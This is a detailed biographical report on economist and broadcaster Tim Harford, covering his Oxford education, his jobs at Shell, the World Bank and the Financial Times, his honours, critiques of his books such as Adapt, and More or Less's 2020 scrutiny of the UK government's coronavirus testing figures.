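# Tim Harford: his career as economist, columnist and broadcaster

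## Education, career and honours

Tim Harford, born in Kent on 27 September 1973, is a British economist, journalist and broadcaster. He is a senior columnist at the Financial Times (FT), where he writes "The Undercover Economist". His best-known book, published in 2005, has the same title. He presents More or Less, a BBC Radio 4 programme that checks numbers in the news, and Cautionary Tales, a podcast from the American company Pushkin Industries that draws lessons from true stories of failure. The *Biography* on his website credits him with ten books, most recently The Truth Detective, which is for children.

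Harford is cautious about calling himself an economist. In Numberphile's 2020 podcast interview *The Importance of Numbers*, host Brady Haran asked whether he had ever held a full-time job as one. Harford cited a year of university lecturing and a period at the oil company Shell, but did not mention his time at the World Bank. He added that he had no PhD and had never been an academic economist in the proper sense, and that his day job was his Financial Times column. He planned very little of this. He told Ashley Lait "I didn't choose my career" when she asked in *Interview with Economist, Tim Harford* what else he might have done for a living.

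### School and Oxford

Harford's family moved from Kent to Handforth, near Manchester, when he was four, then to Chesterfield and finally to Aylesbury in Buckinghamshire. In *Passed/Failed*, an August 2006 feature in The Independent, he recalled that a deputy head at his Chesterfield comprehensive called him in and gave him a test without much explanation. It was the entrance exam for the Buckinghamshire grammar schools, and it got him into Aylesbury Grammar School. At 12 he was editing a Dungeons and Dragons magazine with a print run of about eight. He told Haran that he now sees the hobby as an early sign of what he wanted to do, since he was writing about games as well as playing them, though he never joined a student newspaper and had no training as a journalist.

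In 1992 Harford went to Brasenose College, Oxford, to read Philosophy, Politics and Economics (PPE). He had considered law until someone talked him out of it. A timetable clash at an open day tipped him towards PPE, according to the University of Oxford's *Tim Harford (Brasenose, 1992)* (2016). The course let him put off a decision. Philosophy was the part he cared about, and he meant to drop economics after the first year.

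Harford has given two accounts of why he kept studying economics. In the 2020 interview, he says the economics tutor Peter Sinclair sent him a handwritten letter urging him to take the subject seriously and carry on. In the 2006 feature, a philosophy tutor tells him that the economists think economics is his strength, and agrees with them. Both may well have happened. The 2006 account is closer to the event, but the 2020 one is more specific, and Harford calls Sinclair the reason he became an economist.

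Sinclair taught at Brasenose from 1970 to 1994 and then took a chair at the University of Birmingham. His students included the future prime minister David Cameron and the economist Diane Coyle, as ITV News reported in *Professor who taught David Cameron dies after contracting coronavirus* (2020). He changed Coyle's direction as well as Harford's. According to Brasenose College, Coyle said at Sinclair's memorial service that he had turned her from a philosopher into an economist, and Harford recalled that Sinclair always had time to talk and gave straightforward advice.

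Harford credits both Sinclair and Tony Courakis, also at Brasenose, with getting him hooked on economics. He was drawn in by game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, which he described to Lait as half storytelling and half puzzle solving. He names Thomas Schelling, a game theorist who applied the same tools to nuclear strategy, global warming and giving up smoking, as the economist who influenced him most, and also admires him as a writer.

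Harford graduated with an upper second, which disappointed him. By then he had a job teaching economics for a year at University College Cork, in Ireland. Sinclair, who had moved to Birmingham, had told him about the opening when they met by chance at a bus stop in Oxford. Harford went at 22, which puts the year at 1995–96, and some of his students were older than he was. He enjoyed explaining the subject. Shell had offered him a corporate job, but he turned it down and returned to Oxford for the MPhil, a two-year master's degree in economics.

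Harford's MPhil supervisor was Paul Klemperer, a game theorist who later designed an auction that raised more than £20 billion for the British government. Harford's 1998 thesis, *Sequential auctions with financially constrained bidders*, concerned auctions in which a seller offers several lots one after another to bidders with limited budgets. Money spent on the first lot is not available for the second, so a bidder can benefit from pushing up the price of a lot they do not want, to leave a rival with less to spend on the next.

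Some time after leaving university, Harford visited his old tutor, whom he does not name in the 2006 feature, to ask about doing a PhD. The tutor replied that Harford seemed to have fooled everybody outside the university about his abilities and would be unwise to come back and display his limitations. Harford called this the most wonderful piece of advice.

### Shell, a failed start in consulting, and a first book

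Harford kept his connection with Shell after turning down the corporate job. He worked there before, during and after the MPhil, at first through summer internships and some consulting. His department did scenario planning, which means preparing for the future by working out several plausible but conflicting accounts of it. For a year or more the work was nearly full-time. He enjoyed the company of the political scientists, historians and technology experts in the department, but was less comfortable working for a big multinational.

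Harford told Haran that his boss at Shell was the company's chief economist. Mesure (2013), in the newspaper profile *Tim Harford*, identifies a boss from the scenario team as Vince Cable, later a Liberal Democrat cabinet minister. Cable entered Parliament in 1997, so he could have been in charge only during Harford's earlier spells at Shell.

The dated CV at the end of the same profile is the best guide to the years just after the MPhil. It puts *Dear Undercover Economist*, a book from 2009, in 2012, but its sequence of jobs fits what Harford has said elsewhere. In 1999 he became a management consultant and lasted about three months. A colleague told him that the job required only talking crap and wearing a suit, and that he could do neither. He then worked as a research assistant to John Kay, an economist who wrote for the FT, and went back to Shell for three years.

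At Shell, Harford met David Bodanis, a science writer who had come in to talk about the future of technology. Bodanis had written a popular history of the equation E=mc², and Harford said he would love to write a book that did the same for economics. Bodanis asked, in effect, what was stopping him. Harford began The Undercover Economist in 2001, wrote most of it in 2002 and found a publisher only in 2005. He had no agent and no particular reason to think that anyone would publish it. Harford puts the book's sales at more than 1.5 million copies on his website and at nearly two million in the 2020 interview.

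Harford wrote most of the book that made him famous before he joined the Financial Times, and he had been on the staff there for two years when it came out.

### The Financial Times, the World Bank and the BBC

Harford joined the FT in 2003 as its first Peter Martin Fellow, a post that commemorates one of the newspaper's business columnists. After a year he moved to Washington to join the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies in developing countries. There he and Michael Klein, a World Bank official, wrote The Market for Aid (2005), a book about foreign aid for specialists. The usual count of his ten books, from The Undercover Economist to The Truth Detective, excludes it.

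Harford kept writing for the FT from Washington, which has confused the record of when his column began. The Undercover Economist column is usually dated to 2005, the year the book was published, but nobody seems to have tied that date to a particular issue of the newspaper. His website calls the column long-running and gives no year. He was already writing a column in 2004, so there must have been an earlier one. Judging by the order of dates, it was probably "Dear Economist", which an undated biography from the bookseller Porchlight Books, *About Tim Harford*, lists as a second FT column beside The Undercover Economist. A third column, "Since You Asked", took a sceptical look at the week's news and ran from 2011 to 2014.

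In April 2006 Harford returned to the FT's staff to write about economics. He also joined the editorial board, which is responsible for the newspaper's unsigned leading articles. Some reference works still describe him as a member, but his own *Biography* gives the dates as 2006 to 2009. This report follows the *Biography*, since he would have good reason to mention a current seat if he had one.

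Harford's BBC2 television series, Trust Me, I'm an Economist, began the same year, on 18 August 2006. Some accounts of his life date it to August 2007, but The Independent announced the 2006 date in a piece that gives his age as 32, and he was 33 by August 2007.

Harford has presented More or Less on Radio 4 since October 2007. The journalist Michael Blastland and the economist Andrew Dilnot had created the programme, and when they stopped that year, the BBC looked for another economist to present it. In November 2016 Harford started 50 Things That Made the Modern Economy, a BBC series on economic history. Cautionary Tales, his first show for Pushkin Industries, followed in 2019, and How to Vaccinate the World, a BBC series about Covid-19 vaccines, in November 2020.

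Since 2007 Harford has written the newspaper column and presented the radio programme, while also producing books and podcasts. In 2013 he told Mesure that his job was to find an interesting way to talk about economics, and he saw his part as explaining and inspiring rather than setting policy. He had spoken a few times with the Behavioural Insights Team, the British government's unit for applying psychology to policy, but had no official role.

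### Prizes, fellowships and the OBE

Harford's personal honours, in order of date, are these:

| Year | Honour | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bastiat Prize, joint first | Economic journalism |
| 2010 | Bastiat Prize, joint second | Print journalism |
| 2014 | Economics Commentator of the Year | Commentary on economics |
| 2014–15 | Rybczynski Prize of the Society of Professional Economists | The best economics writing relevant to business |
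| 2015 | Royal Statistical Society award for journalistic excellence | His own writing |
| 2016 | Bastiat Prize | Economic journalism |
| 2018 | Science and Data Commentator of the Year | Commentary on science and data |
| 2019 | OBE (Officer of the Order of the British Empire) | "Services to improving economic understanding" |
| 2020 | Wincott Journalist of the Year | Economic and financial journalism |
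| 2022 | Honorary fellowship of Brasenose College | Awarded as a distinction by his old college |

Harford and the freelance writer Jamie Whyte shared the 2006 Bastiat Prize, named after the nineteenth-century French free-trade advocate Frédéric Bastiat, according to the International Policy Network, which ran the prize. The network described them as co-winners in its announcement of the 2010 finalists, available as Reason Foundation's *IPN Announces 2010 Bastiat Prize Finalists* (2010). Several biographical notes date Harford's first win to 2007, but Reason Foundation's *Bastiat Prize Winners* lists Amit Varma of the Indian newspaper Mint as that year's winner. It also shows Harford and Whyte tying again in 2010, for second place.

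The Bastiat Prize favours a particular point of view, and its stated purpose is to reward writing that explains "the institutions of a free society". *Bastiat Lives!*, a report on the 2006 dinner from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, singled out a Harford article that mocked worries about trade deficits. Harford has called himself a "free-markety person", so the prize suits him, though in the same 2013 conversation he said he was very worried about inequality becoming entrenched. The Rybczynski Prize and the statisticians' award come from professional bodies, so they are better evidence of what economists and statisticians think of his work.

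The Royal Statistical Society gave More or Less awards in 2010 and 2013, and special commendations in 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2018. These went to the programme and its whole team, although Porchlight Books credits the 2010 award to Harford alone. He won an award from the society for his own writing in 2015, as his speaking agency, F4 Group, states in *Tim Harford*. The society has also made him an honorary fellow, a title he held by November 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen used it to introduce him in Conversations with Tyler's *Tim Harford on Persuasion and Popular Economics (Ep. 87)*.

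From 2011 to 2017 Harford sat on the council of the Royal Economic Society, the professional association of British economists. He was also a visiting fellow of Cass Business School in London around 2010.

The records do not settle his present link with Nuffield College, Oxford, a graduate college that specialises in the social sciences. The University of Oxford described him as a visiting fellow there in 2016, and Brasenose College's *Honorary Fellows* still does, but his own website calls him an associate member. Nuffield College's *Associate Members* defines the group as academics working with the college's researchers on particular projects. The rule cannot be very strict, because the list includes John Burn-Murdoch, the FT's chief data reporter, but Harford is not on it. Perhaps his associate membership has lapsed and his website is out of date, or perhaps he is still a visiting fellow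 and the website has the wrong title. He was certainly a visiting fellow in 2016, but for 2026 it is safer to describe him as an honorary fellow of Brasenose, the college where he had once planned to give up economics and which gave him that title in 2022.

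## Explaining ideas in columns, books and podcasts

When Harford explains an economic idea, he usually starts with something familiar or a true story, finds a puzzle in it, and then brings in the theory or research that solves the puzzle. His column *I was wrong about Bad Girl Books* (2026) follows this pattern. A shop specialising in romantasy, a mixture of romance and fantasy, announced that it would open near the centre of Oxford. Harford thought it was doomed because it would compete with Amazon and the many bookshops within a short walk. But customers queued down the street on opening day, and they were still queuing when he came back from a couple of weeks away.

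Harford then imagines an Oxford committee for approving new bookshops. He writes that, as an author and an economist, he would be overqualified to serve on it, and that he would have rejected this bookshop. After this example, he introduces a theory from John Kay, the economist he once worked for as a research assistant. Kay's phrase for what markets do well is "disciplined pluralism". Pluralism means many people can try out their ideas and no single committee can veto them. Discipline means ideas customers don't want fail before they use up too many resources. Kay thinks most textbooks leave this out because they concentrate on how prices balance supply and demand.

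The column makes a better case for pluralism than for discipline. The queues came in the shop's first summer, when romantasy authors were appearing there at weekends. Harford claims only "a flying start", and one good summer doesn't show that a shop will last.

### The Undercover Economist and the used-car market

Harford wrote *The Undercover Economist* because he kept seeing things around him that he had learned about in economics classes, and he wanted to tell somebody. He began writing in 2001, after his conversation with David Bodanis at Shell. He told Numberphile that when he finished the first draft he didn't mind if nobody ever read it, because he had enjoyed writing it.

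The book had sold 1 million copies in almost 30 languages by May 2011, according to Michigan Public's *'Adapt'* (2011). Harford has since given two totals: 1.5 million on his website and nearly two million in September 2020. The website figure is probably older, because the same page calls Cautionary Tales, which began in 2019, his new podcast.

According to the subtitle of its American edition, the book explains why you can never buy a decent used car. Harford takes the explanation from a 1970 paper by the American economist George Akerlof, and the NZ Herald printed Harford's version. In it, half the used cars on sale are good ones, or "peaches", and half are worthless "lemons". A peach is worth £5,000 to a buyer and £4,000 to its seller. Sellers know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell.

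To a buyer, a car with an even chance of being a peach is worth £2,500 on average. To a seller who was equally ignorant it would be worth £2,000, so any price between the two looks fair. But sellers aren't ignorant, and nobody who owns a peach will part with it for £2,500. Offering more doesn't solve the problem, because the lemons stay on sale:

| Buyer offers | Cars on sale | Average value to the buyer | Buyer's average loss |
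|---|---|---|---|
| £2,500 | Lemons only | £0 | £2,500 |
| £4,001 | Peaches and lemons | £2,500 | £1,501 |

Buyers therefore stop making serious offers, owners of good cars keep them, and only lemons sell, for next to nothing. Each sale of a good car would have created £1,000 of value, the difference between what the car is worth to the buyer and to the seller. That value is lost, and sellers gain nothing from their inside information.

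How badly the market fails depends on the share of lemons. If 90 per cent of the cars were peaches, a buyer would pay up to £4,500 for one at random, and owners of peaches would sell. With Harford's prices, the market recovers once 80 per cent of the cars are peaches, because an average car is then worth £4,000 to a buyer. Harford doesn't do this sum, but he says that less extreme assumptions lead to less extreme breakdowns. He also applies the idea to restaurants in Leicester Square. Tourists come once and can't tell good food from bad, so the good restaurants open where local people will recognise them.

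Harford told the story again, this time against himself, in a column for the American online magazine Slate. He had just bought a second-hand Volvo from his brother-in-law to reduce the risk of getting a lemon, and the clutch burned out in less than a fortnight. Duck of Minerva's *Lemony Smarket* (2006), a blog post, quoted the column on 2 May 2006. Harford admits that the used-car market hasn't disappeared and that economists disagree about how much of it Akerlof's model explains, but he thinks this is beside the point because the idea matters far more in markets such as health insurance. Healthy people who can't get a discount may go without cover. The average cost of insuring everyone else then rises, so premiums go up and more healthy people leave.

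The economic historian Avner Offer tested the story in *The Markup for Lemons* (2007), using 4,032 observations of how American and British cars lost value between the 1950s and the early 1970s. If buyers feared lemons among nearly new cars, those cars should have lost an unusual amount of value in their first year, but they didn't. The drop in value when a car leaves the showroom was mostly the gap between dealers' selling and buying prices. Warranties covered much of the risk, and a buyer could usually find a good used car. Offer did see signs of Akerlof's problem in older cars, on which dealers charged higher markups until they stopped trading in them.

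Offer cites Harford's subtitle, which the British edition left out, as a sign that the lemons story had become conventional wisdom. He also says that Akerlof's insight remains powerful whatever happens in the car market. The same seems true of Harford's version, which teaches the mechanism very well but describes the actual used-car trade rather badly. Harford was careful about the difference in Slate but less so in the book, where he wrote that second-hand cars tend to be cheap and of poor quality.

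### From "Dear Economist" to Messy

In the column The Undercover Economist, Harford can pick an everyday event that suits his idea. For "Dear Economist", readers sent in problems about love or etiquette, and he had to find economics to answer them. He told Conversations with Tyler that the column was supposed to be a joke, but he was never sure what voice to use because he thought the economic advice was brilliant half the time and terrible the other half. The book Dear Undercover Economist (2009) collects the letters and his replies.

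In *The Logic of Life* (2008), Harford argues that people behave rationally more often than they seem to, even when they gamble or commit crimes. By "rationally" he means that they respond to costs and benefits. Marginal Revolution's *The Lively and Logical Logic of Life* (2008), a review by an academic, suggested that it might be the best available introduction to this approach. The reviewer also mentioned, but chose not to dwell on, the awkward case of the drug dealers in the bestseller *Freakonomics* who risk their lives for the minimum wage. Danny Reviews' *The Logic of Life* (2008) was more critical, finding that Harford always approached his subjects from the same angle and gave too little background on the studies he used for readers to connect them with anything else they knew. This is a weakness in a book with such a general thesis, because another example of hidden logic adds less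 than examining a case where the logic seems to fail.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 made such books harder to write. Harford told Cowen that when Freakonomics came out in 2005, an author could plausibly present economists as able to solve any problem, but that this was much harder by 2009. He thinks the profession deserved about a quarter of the damage to its reputation. The Undercover Economist Strikes Back (2013) was his first book on macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. He had always preferred individual behaviour and game theory, and he told Mesure that he began the book out of "a sense of duty" but had come to like the subject by the halfway point. He hoped to revive the confidence of the years after the Second World War, when people thought they understood the economy well enough to intervene and improve it. One policy he advocates in the book is to promise a bit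 of inflation.

Harford argues in *Messy* (2016) that creativity and resilience depend on some disorder. Drawing on Jane Jacobs's writing about cities, he told Knowledge at Wharton that putting industry, homes and shops in separate zones makes a tidy map but dull streets and a fragile arrangement. The book opens with the pianist Keith Jarrett improvising a concert in Cologne on a bad piano. The recording has sold 3.5 million copies, more than any other solo piano album, according to a blog at the University of Southampton.

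A listener once emailed Harford to say that he had got the story of Jarrett's concert on a bad piano completely wrong and that she could no longer trust him. He checked his sources and hers and found that both supported him, and she agreed. So the story is probably accurate, but it isn't good evidence that obstacles help musicians, because nobody releases the recording when a bad piano ruins a concert.

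### Adapt and its three rules

Adapt (2011) is Harford's most ambitious argument. He claims that the world is too complicated for leaders and experts to plan their way through, and that trial and error works better. He compares markets with evolution: in both, as he puts it in Research Live's *Keep calm and embrace failure*, a simple process of trying variants, weeding out failures and copying successes produces astonishing complexity. He names his rules after Peter Palchinsky, a Russian mining engineer who criticised the human cost of Soviet industrialisation and whom Stalin's government executed in 1929, as tutor2u's *review of adapt by tim harford* recounts. Jarche, in *Adapting*, copied the rules out from the first chapter. In short, they are:

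1. Look for new ideas and try new things.
2. Try them on a scale where you can survive failure.
3. Look for feedback and learn from your mistakes as you go.

In *The Benefits of Safe Mistakes*, an essay accompanying the book, Harford shows why people need such rules. Johannes Gutenberg's printing press changed the world, but printing his Bible bankrupted him. Later printers discovered only by trying things that they could make money from indulgences, leaflets that promised relief from divine punishment. The comedian Chris Rock follows the second rule when he tests new material in a small club, failing up to 40 or 50 times before he takes it on tour.

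People find the third rule hard. Harford's example is Frank, a contestant on the game show Deal or No Deal, whom the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and his colleagues studied. Frank owned a sealed box with an unknown prize, and a "Banker" offered him cash to stop playing. When the box was worth just over $100,000 on average, Frank refused $75,000. His next choice eliminated the jackpot, and the average fell to $2,508. From then on he turned down every offer, even $6,000 when his box held either $10 or $10,000, an average of $5,005, and he went home with $10. Poker players call this "going on tilt", and Harford sees the same behaviour in investors who cling to falling shares and managers who keep paying for failed projects.

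Harford asks people who have heard him speak to name one thing he should do differently, but they rarely can. The best answer he has had came from a senior person at TED, the conference organisation, after a talk about the Spitfire. The man told him to show a photograph next time, because many of the audience weren't British and didn't know what a Spitfire was.

The essay also cites evidence that doesn't depend on a single story. The economists Kathy Fogel, Randall Morck and Bernard Yeung listed the ten largest employers in each of 44 countries, and found that economies grew faster where the names on the list changed more quickly. Harford says the link even seems to be causal, because high turnover in one year goes with fast growth over the following decade. But that timing doesn't establish causation, because a reform that opened a country to competition could displace the old employers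 first and raise growth later, without the turnover causing the growth.

Most reviewers liked *Adapt*. On his page about the book, Harford quotes the review in *Nature*, which said the book would be hard to improve. The reviewer, Ridley, was likely to be sympathetic because he had applied ideas from natural selection to the economy in his own book. City AM's *Learning from mistakes for success* called Harford a much more careful writer than Malcolm Gladwell and less reliant on anecdotes.

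The writer Tom Slee disagreed. In a long review, he accused Harford of cherry-picking cases where trial and error had worked, and tried to prove that it can't be the best strategy at every level of a system (Slee, 2011). Suppose a government lets firms choose how to run themselves. If some rigidly centralised firms do well, then trial and error isn't the best strategy for a firm. If only the experimenting firms do well, the government should order every firm to experiment, but imposing one policy on everyone is the opposite of trial and error.

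The proof is too neat. The government would need some trial and error to find out which firms do best, and a firm under orders to experiment could still choose what to try. Slee's examples are harder to answer:

- Harford praises the grocery chain Whole Foods for giving power to its shop-floor teams. Slee points to Walmart, which did very well while controlling the temperature of its stores from its headquarters in Arkansas.
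- Harford admires the choreographer Twyla Tharp for accepting that her show had failed and reworking it. He also admires the biologist Mario Capecchi, who ignored the funding agency that rejected his project, paid for it out of other grants, and won a Nobel Prize.
- Harford mentions the first version of Google's Android phone software as one of the company's flops. Google kept going, and by 2011 Android was the most widely used smartphone system in the world.

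Like Frank, Capecchi and Google carried on after bad news. Harford's third rule is to learn from feedback, but it doesn't help people judge when the feedback is wrong, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

Slee also thinks that Harford trusts markets too much. A café that serves bad coffee soon loses customers, but during the bubble before the financial crisis, prices and profits misled investors for a long time. Slee offers little in place of Harford's rules except the thought that there is no recipe for success. Still, his objection about markets stands, and Harford has since only partly answered it. In the Bad Girl Books column, Harford grants that a bubble can postpone the reckoning, "but not for ever". He doesn't discuss there how much the reckoning harms people who never invested.

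The political scientist Henry Farrell, who recommended the review in *Tom Slee on Adapt* (2011), put the difficulty more abstractly, saying that evolutionary selection differs from deliberate experiment. Harford writes that economies succeed because businesses fail, but this doesn't help the businesses that fail. His second rule is about making sure experimenters survive, whereas evolution depends on most of them dying.

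By 2019 Harford was himself making a point much like Slee's. Cowen suggested that anyone who believed in Adapt should have some sympathy for Brexit, since more separate governments can try more things. Harford replied that the answer depends on the level you look at, because the European Union prevents some experiments and makes others possible. He said he had recommended small experiments that yield a lot of information cheaply, and that neither Brexit nor the EU was one of those.

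### Stories on the air

Harford's broadcast series depend on stories even more than his books do. In 50 Things That Made the Modern Economy, he spent nine minutes on each invention and its often unexpected effects. The BBC World Service ran the first series in 2016–17 and a second in 2019–20. They became the books Fifty Things That Made the Modern Economy and The Next Fifty Things That Made the Modern Economy. Before the first series, everyone told him to include Gutenberg's press. He chose paper instead, reasoning that mass-producing writing is pointless without a cheap surface to put it on. He covered the press in the last episode of the second series, which was about why Gutenberg struggled to make money from it.

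Cautionary Tales, a podcast that began in November 2019, is entirely about failure. Harford presents it as an adult version of the frightening fairy tales that people tell children, but with true stories. Actors often play the historical figures. The first season had 14 episodes over eight months, and the fourth had 31 between January 2023 and January 2024. Harford performed an episode live in Bristol in 2022. By 2026 the podcast had a supporters' club on the membership site Patreon and joint episodes with other shows.

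One of these joint episodes, made with the podcast Business History and released in August 2026, is about the carmaker John DeLorean. Harford's summary of it, in *Cautionary Tales* (2026), shows how he builds a story:

1. He starts with something people know, the car from the film Back to the Future.
2. He introduces a hero with an attractive plan. DeLorean wants to build a futuristic sports car in stainless steel, with doors that open upwards like wings.
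3. The hero gets his chance, with a catch. The British government will pay, provided that he builds his factory in a troubled part of Northern Ireland.
4. Things go wrong. Production stumbles, the cars don't sell, and DeLorean fiddles the numbers.
5. With the company close to ruin, a neighbour offers to rescue it if DeLorean will join a cocaine deal.

The summary stops at the offer, to make people listen. It doesn't state a lesson, but DeLorean, like Frank, seems to have raised the stakes after a loss when he should have walked away. One spectacular collapse can't show how often governments lose money when they back a new company, or whether a more cautious founder would have saved this one.

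Cowen has long warned people not to take stories too seriously, and Harford acknowledged this when they talked. He defends telling them partly because mistakes are informative, since we often understand how a thing works only when it breaks, much as doctors have learned about the healthy brain from injured ones. His other reason is persuasion. People easily dismiss familiar facts that are shouted at them again, he said, but a writer who makes them curious has a chance of changing their minds. An anecdote isn't enough for this, because a "proper story" needs a protagonist, twists, highs and lows.

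This is a good account of why stories hold people's attention, but it doesn't answer Slee's complaint that well-told stories are a shaky foundation for general rules. A persuasive story changes minds whether or not it is typical. One remedy, which Harford learned from scenario planning at Shell, is to follow a convincing story with an equally convincing one that contradicts it, though he usually tells only one in his books and podcasts.

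## Checking numbers on More or Less

More or Less began in 2001, six years before Harford took over, as a one-off series of six programmes produced by Michael Blastland and presented by Andrew Dilnot. *BBC's "More or Less" and COVID-19*, by McConway, who advised the programme for the Open University from 2005 to 2016, dates the pilot to 2003. But Harford said in 2020 that the programme was nearly 20 years old, which fits 2001 better.

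A Radio 4 episode lasts about half an hour and has around four items, and there are usually three series a year. The World Service edition runs all year, lasts about ten minutes and generally has one item. The BBC treats the programme as news and current affairs, so the team often changes its plans just before a broadcast. Many of the best items begin with questions from the audience, whom the presenters always call "loyal listeners". One asked whether all the world's jam, spread out, would cover Liechtenstein.

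### How the team checks a claim

The More or Less team often begins a check by asking where a number came from. Harford told Numberphile that people tend to imagine figures coming from a big spreadsheet somewhere, when somebody has to collect them, and sometimes nobody has. In April 2020, the team examined Home Secretary Priti Patel's statement that burglary and shoplifting had fallen during the Covid-19 lockdown. Nobody had published the full data, and the available figures were hard to interpret, although the claim was plausible with most shops shut and most people at home.

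The team also asks what a number counts. One listener thought an NHS leaflet had exaggerated how many infections could follow from a single case if each infected person infects 2.5 others. The leaflet was right, because its total included the people infected at every stage, not only the last. Six rounds of infection produce about 244 cases in the final round, but about 406 altogether, including the first.

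Some numbers mean little without a comparison. Many NHS staff died in the first wave, but the NHS employs so many people that some would have died even if their jobs carried no extra risk. The team tried to compare their deaths with the national rate for people of the same ages. This was tricky, partly because people in work tend to be healthier than people who aren't. The evidence was much clearer for London bus drivers, a far smaller group, whose death rate was considerably higher than expected.

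Most often the team interviews a specialist, who may correct Harford. In one episode he suggested that lockdown might not have caused the fall in deaths. British deaths had peaked on 8 April, 16 days after lockdown began. If people typically die longer than that after catching the virus, infections must have peaked before lockdown. On 29 April Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, explained on the programme why this reasoning was wrong. Some patients die much later than most, which raises the average time between infection and death. Subtracting that average from the date when deaths peaked therefore doesn't reliably give the date when infections peaked, and the data couldn't settle whether lockdown had been decisive.

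Finally, if a claim isn't true, Harford wants the team to say what is. This was the difficult part of its best-known work in 2020, on the government's figures for coronavirus tests.

### The 100,000 tests

On 2 April 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, set a goal of 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. Full Fact (2020), a British fact-checking charity, pointed out that later that day the prime minister's office promised to test 100,000 people a day. These are different promises, because one person may need several tests. A government document of 4 April made clear that the target was for tests.

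On 1 May Hancock announced that there had been 122,347 tests the day before. But John Newton of Public Health England confirmed to journalists that officials counted kits for homes and satellite centres when they sent them out, whether or not anyone had used them. Full Fact's *Has the government really hit 100,000 tests a day* (2020) reports that the total included 27,497 home kits and 12,872 kits for satellite centres. Without those kits, the total was 81,978.

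On 20 May, More or Less examined the testing figures for 15 May. *We were promised 100,000 tests by end April, rising to 200,000* (Owl, 2020), a post on a local blog, reproduces the main passage as written down by a listener. The reporter excluded posted kits, because nobody knew how many people had used them, and research tests, because the government didn't count people who took those tests as having been tested.

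| | 30 April | 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the government announced | 122,347 | 136,486 |
| Tests left after the subtractions | 81,978 | 69,900 |
| People tested | 73,191 | 43,298 |

The middle row isn't directly comparable with the others, since Full Fact didn't subtract research tests. On either day, though, the government could pass 100,000 only by including kits it had merely sent out or tests it didn't use for diagnosis.

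The listener concluded that the real number of tests was less than a third of the official figure. The number of people tested was less than a third of that figure, but the 69,900 tests were about half of it. Even a keen follower of the programme had confused tests with people tested, which the programme was trying to separate. The 69,900 is also a minimum, because it excludes posted kits, some of which must have been used, and research tests, which were real tests with a different purpose.

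David Norgrove (2020), chair of the official watchdog, the UK Statistics Authority, had already written to Hancock on 11 May to ask whether the target referred to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested. After a further letter from Norgrove, Hancock (2020) replied on 11 June that his department had set up the programme "at great speed" and in the face of urgent need.

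In the government's defence, the Department of Health and Social Care's *A testing target why does the 100k target matter* (2020) explains that the target was meant to motivate the programme and set the scale of its ambition. Daily tests had reached 25,000 only on 23 April, and even the lower figure for 30 April was roughly three times that. But a target can speed up work without anyone overstating the result. Allan Wilson, president of the Institute of Biomedical Science, told Full Fact that the number was "pretty meaningless" and had distracted from getting tests to the people who needed them.

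### Neutral on the BBC, free in the FT

Harford was blunter about the tests in print. In *Statistics, lies and the virus* (2020), an essay for the FT's magazine, he wrote that ministers "repeatedly deceived the public" by using misleading definitions. The reporter on More or Less had explained how the government could keep claiming success, and left listeners to form their own opinion.

Harford told Conversations with Tyler in November 2019 that he tries to be as neutral as possible when he works for the BBC, though he is sure he doesn't always succeed, and that he finds it "quite addictive" to see both sides of everything. In his FT columns he can say what he likes. He checked both sides' claims during the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, but he also thought leaving was a terrible idea that would particularly harm the people who had voted for it.

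Harford practises BBC neutrality by applying the same tests to every party's numbers, and he can still say that a number is false. A listener who knows his views on Brexit might still wonder whether they affect which claims he checks, and couldn't tell from a single episode.

By 2019 he had doubts about the referendum checks for another reason. The Leave campaign had painted on a bus the claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week, and suggested spending the money on the NHS. Harford calls the claim a lie, but he told Cowen that "we fact-checked it too much and called too much attention to it". The constant rebuttals kept people talking about the subject the campaign had chosen. He thinks some politicians now tell lies they want others to catch, because the argument that follows crowds out other subjects. He advises fact-checkers to correct the claim, show their evidence, link to more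 information and move on.

This is plausible, but Harford doesn't show that people would have talked less about the bus if fact-checkers had ignored it. He also didn't move on quickly from the government's coronavirus test figures, where he says the team was "chasing them down and holding them to account". Persistence made more sense there because the government announced a new total every day and ministers had to answer to a statistics watchdog that was asking the same questions. The Leave campaign had no such reason to change its number.

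### The method as a book

While writing *How to Make the World Add Up*, Harford told Cowen that he wanted the book to help people think like fact-checkers, but more wisely and without despairing of the truth. It came out in Britain in September 2020 and in North America the following February as *The Data Detective*. It has ten rules of thumb that he picked up on *More or Less*.

Several of the rules are questions the programme usually asks. Whittlestone (2021), in *Book notes how to make the world add up Tim Harford*, paraphrases the third as asking whether we understand the labels, the fourth as looking for comparisons and the fifth as finding out where the statistics came from. Other rules go further, such as asking who or what is missing from the data and putting tough questions to people who rely on algorithms. A review in The Independent found the rules decent guides for ordinary readers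 of the news, though it admitted that they sound banal in summary.

Harford's worry about despair comes from the career of Darrell Huff, the American journalist who wrote How to Lie with Statistics (1954). The book taught readers to spot tricks with numbers, and many statisticians still admire it. Huff later told a US Senate committee that the link between smoking and cancer was as flimsy as the correlation between storks and babies. The tobacco industry also paid him to work on a sequel about smoking, which never came out. In the same year as Huff's first book on statistics, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published some of the first strong evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Harford thinks scepticism has its place, but warns that it easily turns into cynicism, which the tobacco industry exploited by spreading doubt about evidence like theirs.

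The first rule is to notice your feelings about a claim, and Harford explains why with one of the book's opening stories. Abraham Bredius was a leading Dutch authority on Vermeer, so revered that people called him "the Pope". In the 1930s he declared a painting by the forger Han van Meegeren to be a lost Vermeer masterpiece. Harford says on Cautionary Tales that the forgery wasn't even very convincing. Bredius knew enough to recognise the fake, but the picture moved him and fitted what he already believed about Vermeer, so he used his knowledge to justify the conclusion he wanted. Harford thinks people who are good with statistics can fool themselves in the same way.

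Years before the book came out, Harford himself shared a misleading graph with tens of thousands of Twitter followers. It was a Washington Post graph he had seen on Twitter that seemed to show a rapid rise in support for gay marriage, which pleased him because he supports it. The first reply asked whether he had looked at the axes. Some of the surveys were decades apart and others only a few years, but the graph squeezed the gaps together, which made the pace of change misleading. In Founding Fuel's *Tim Harford on sensemaking and storytelling*, he recommends counting to ten, or at least to three, before sharing anything.

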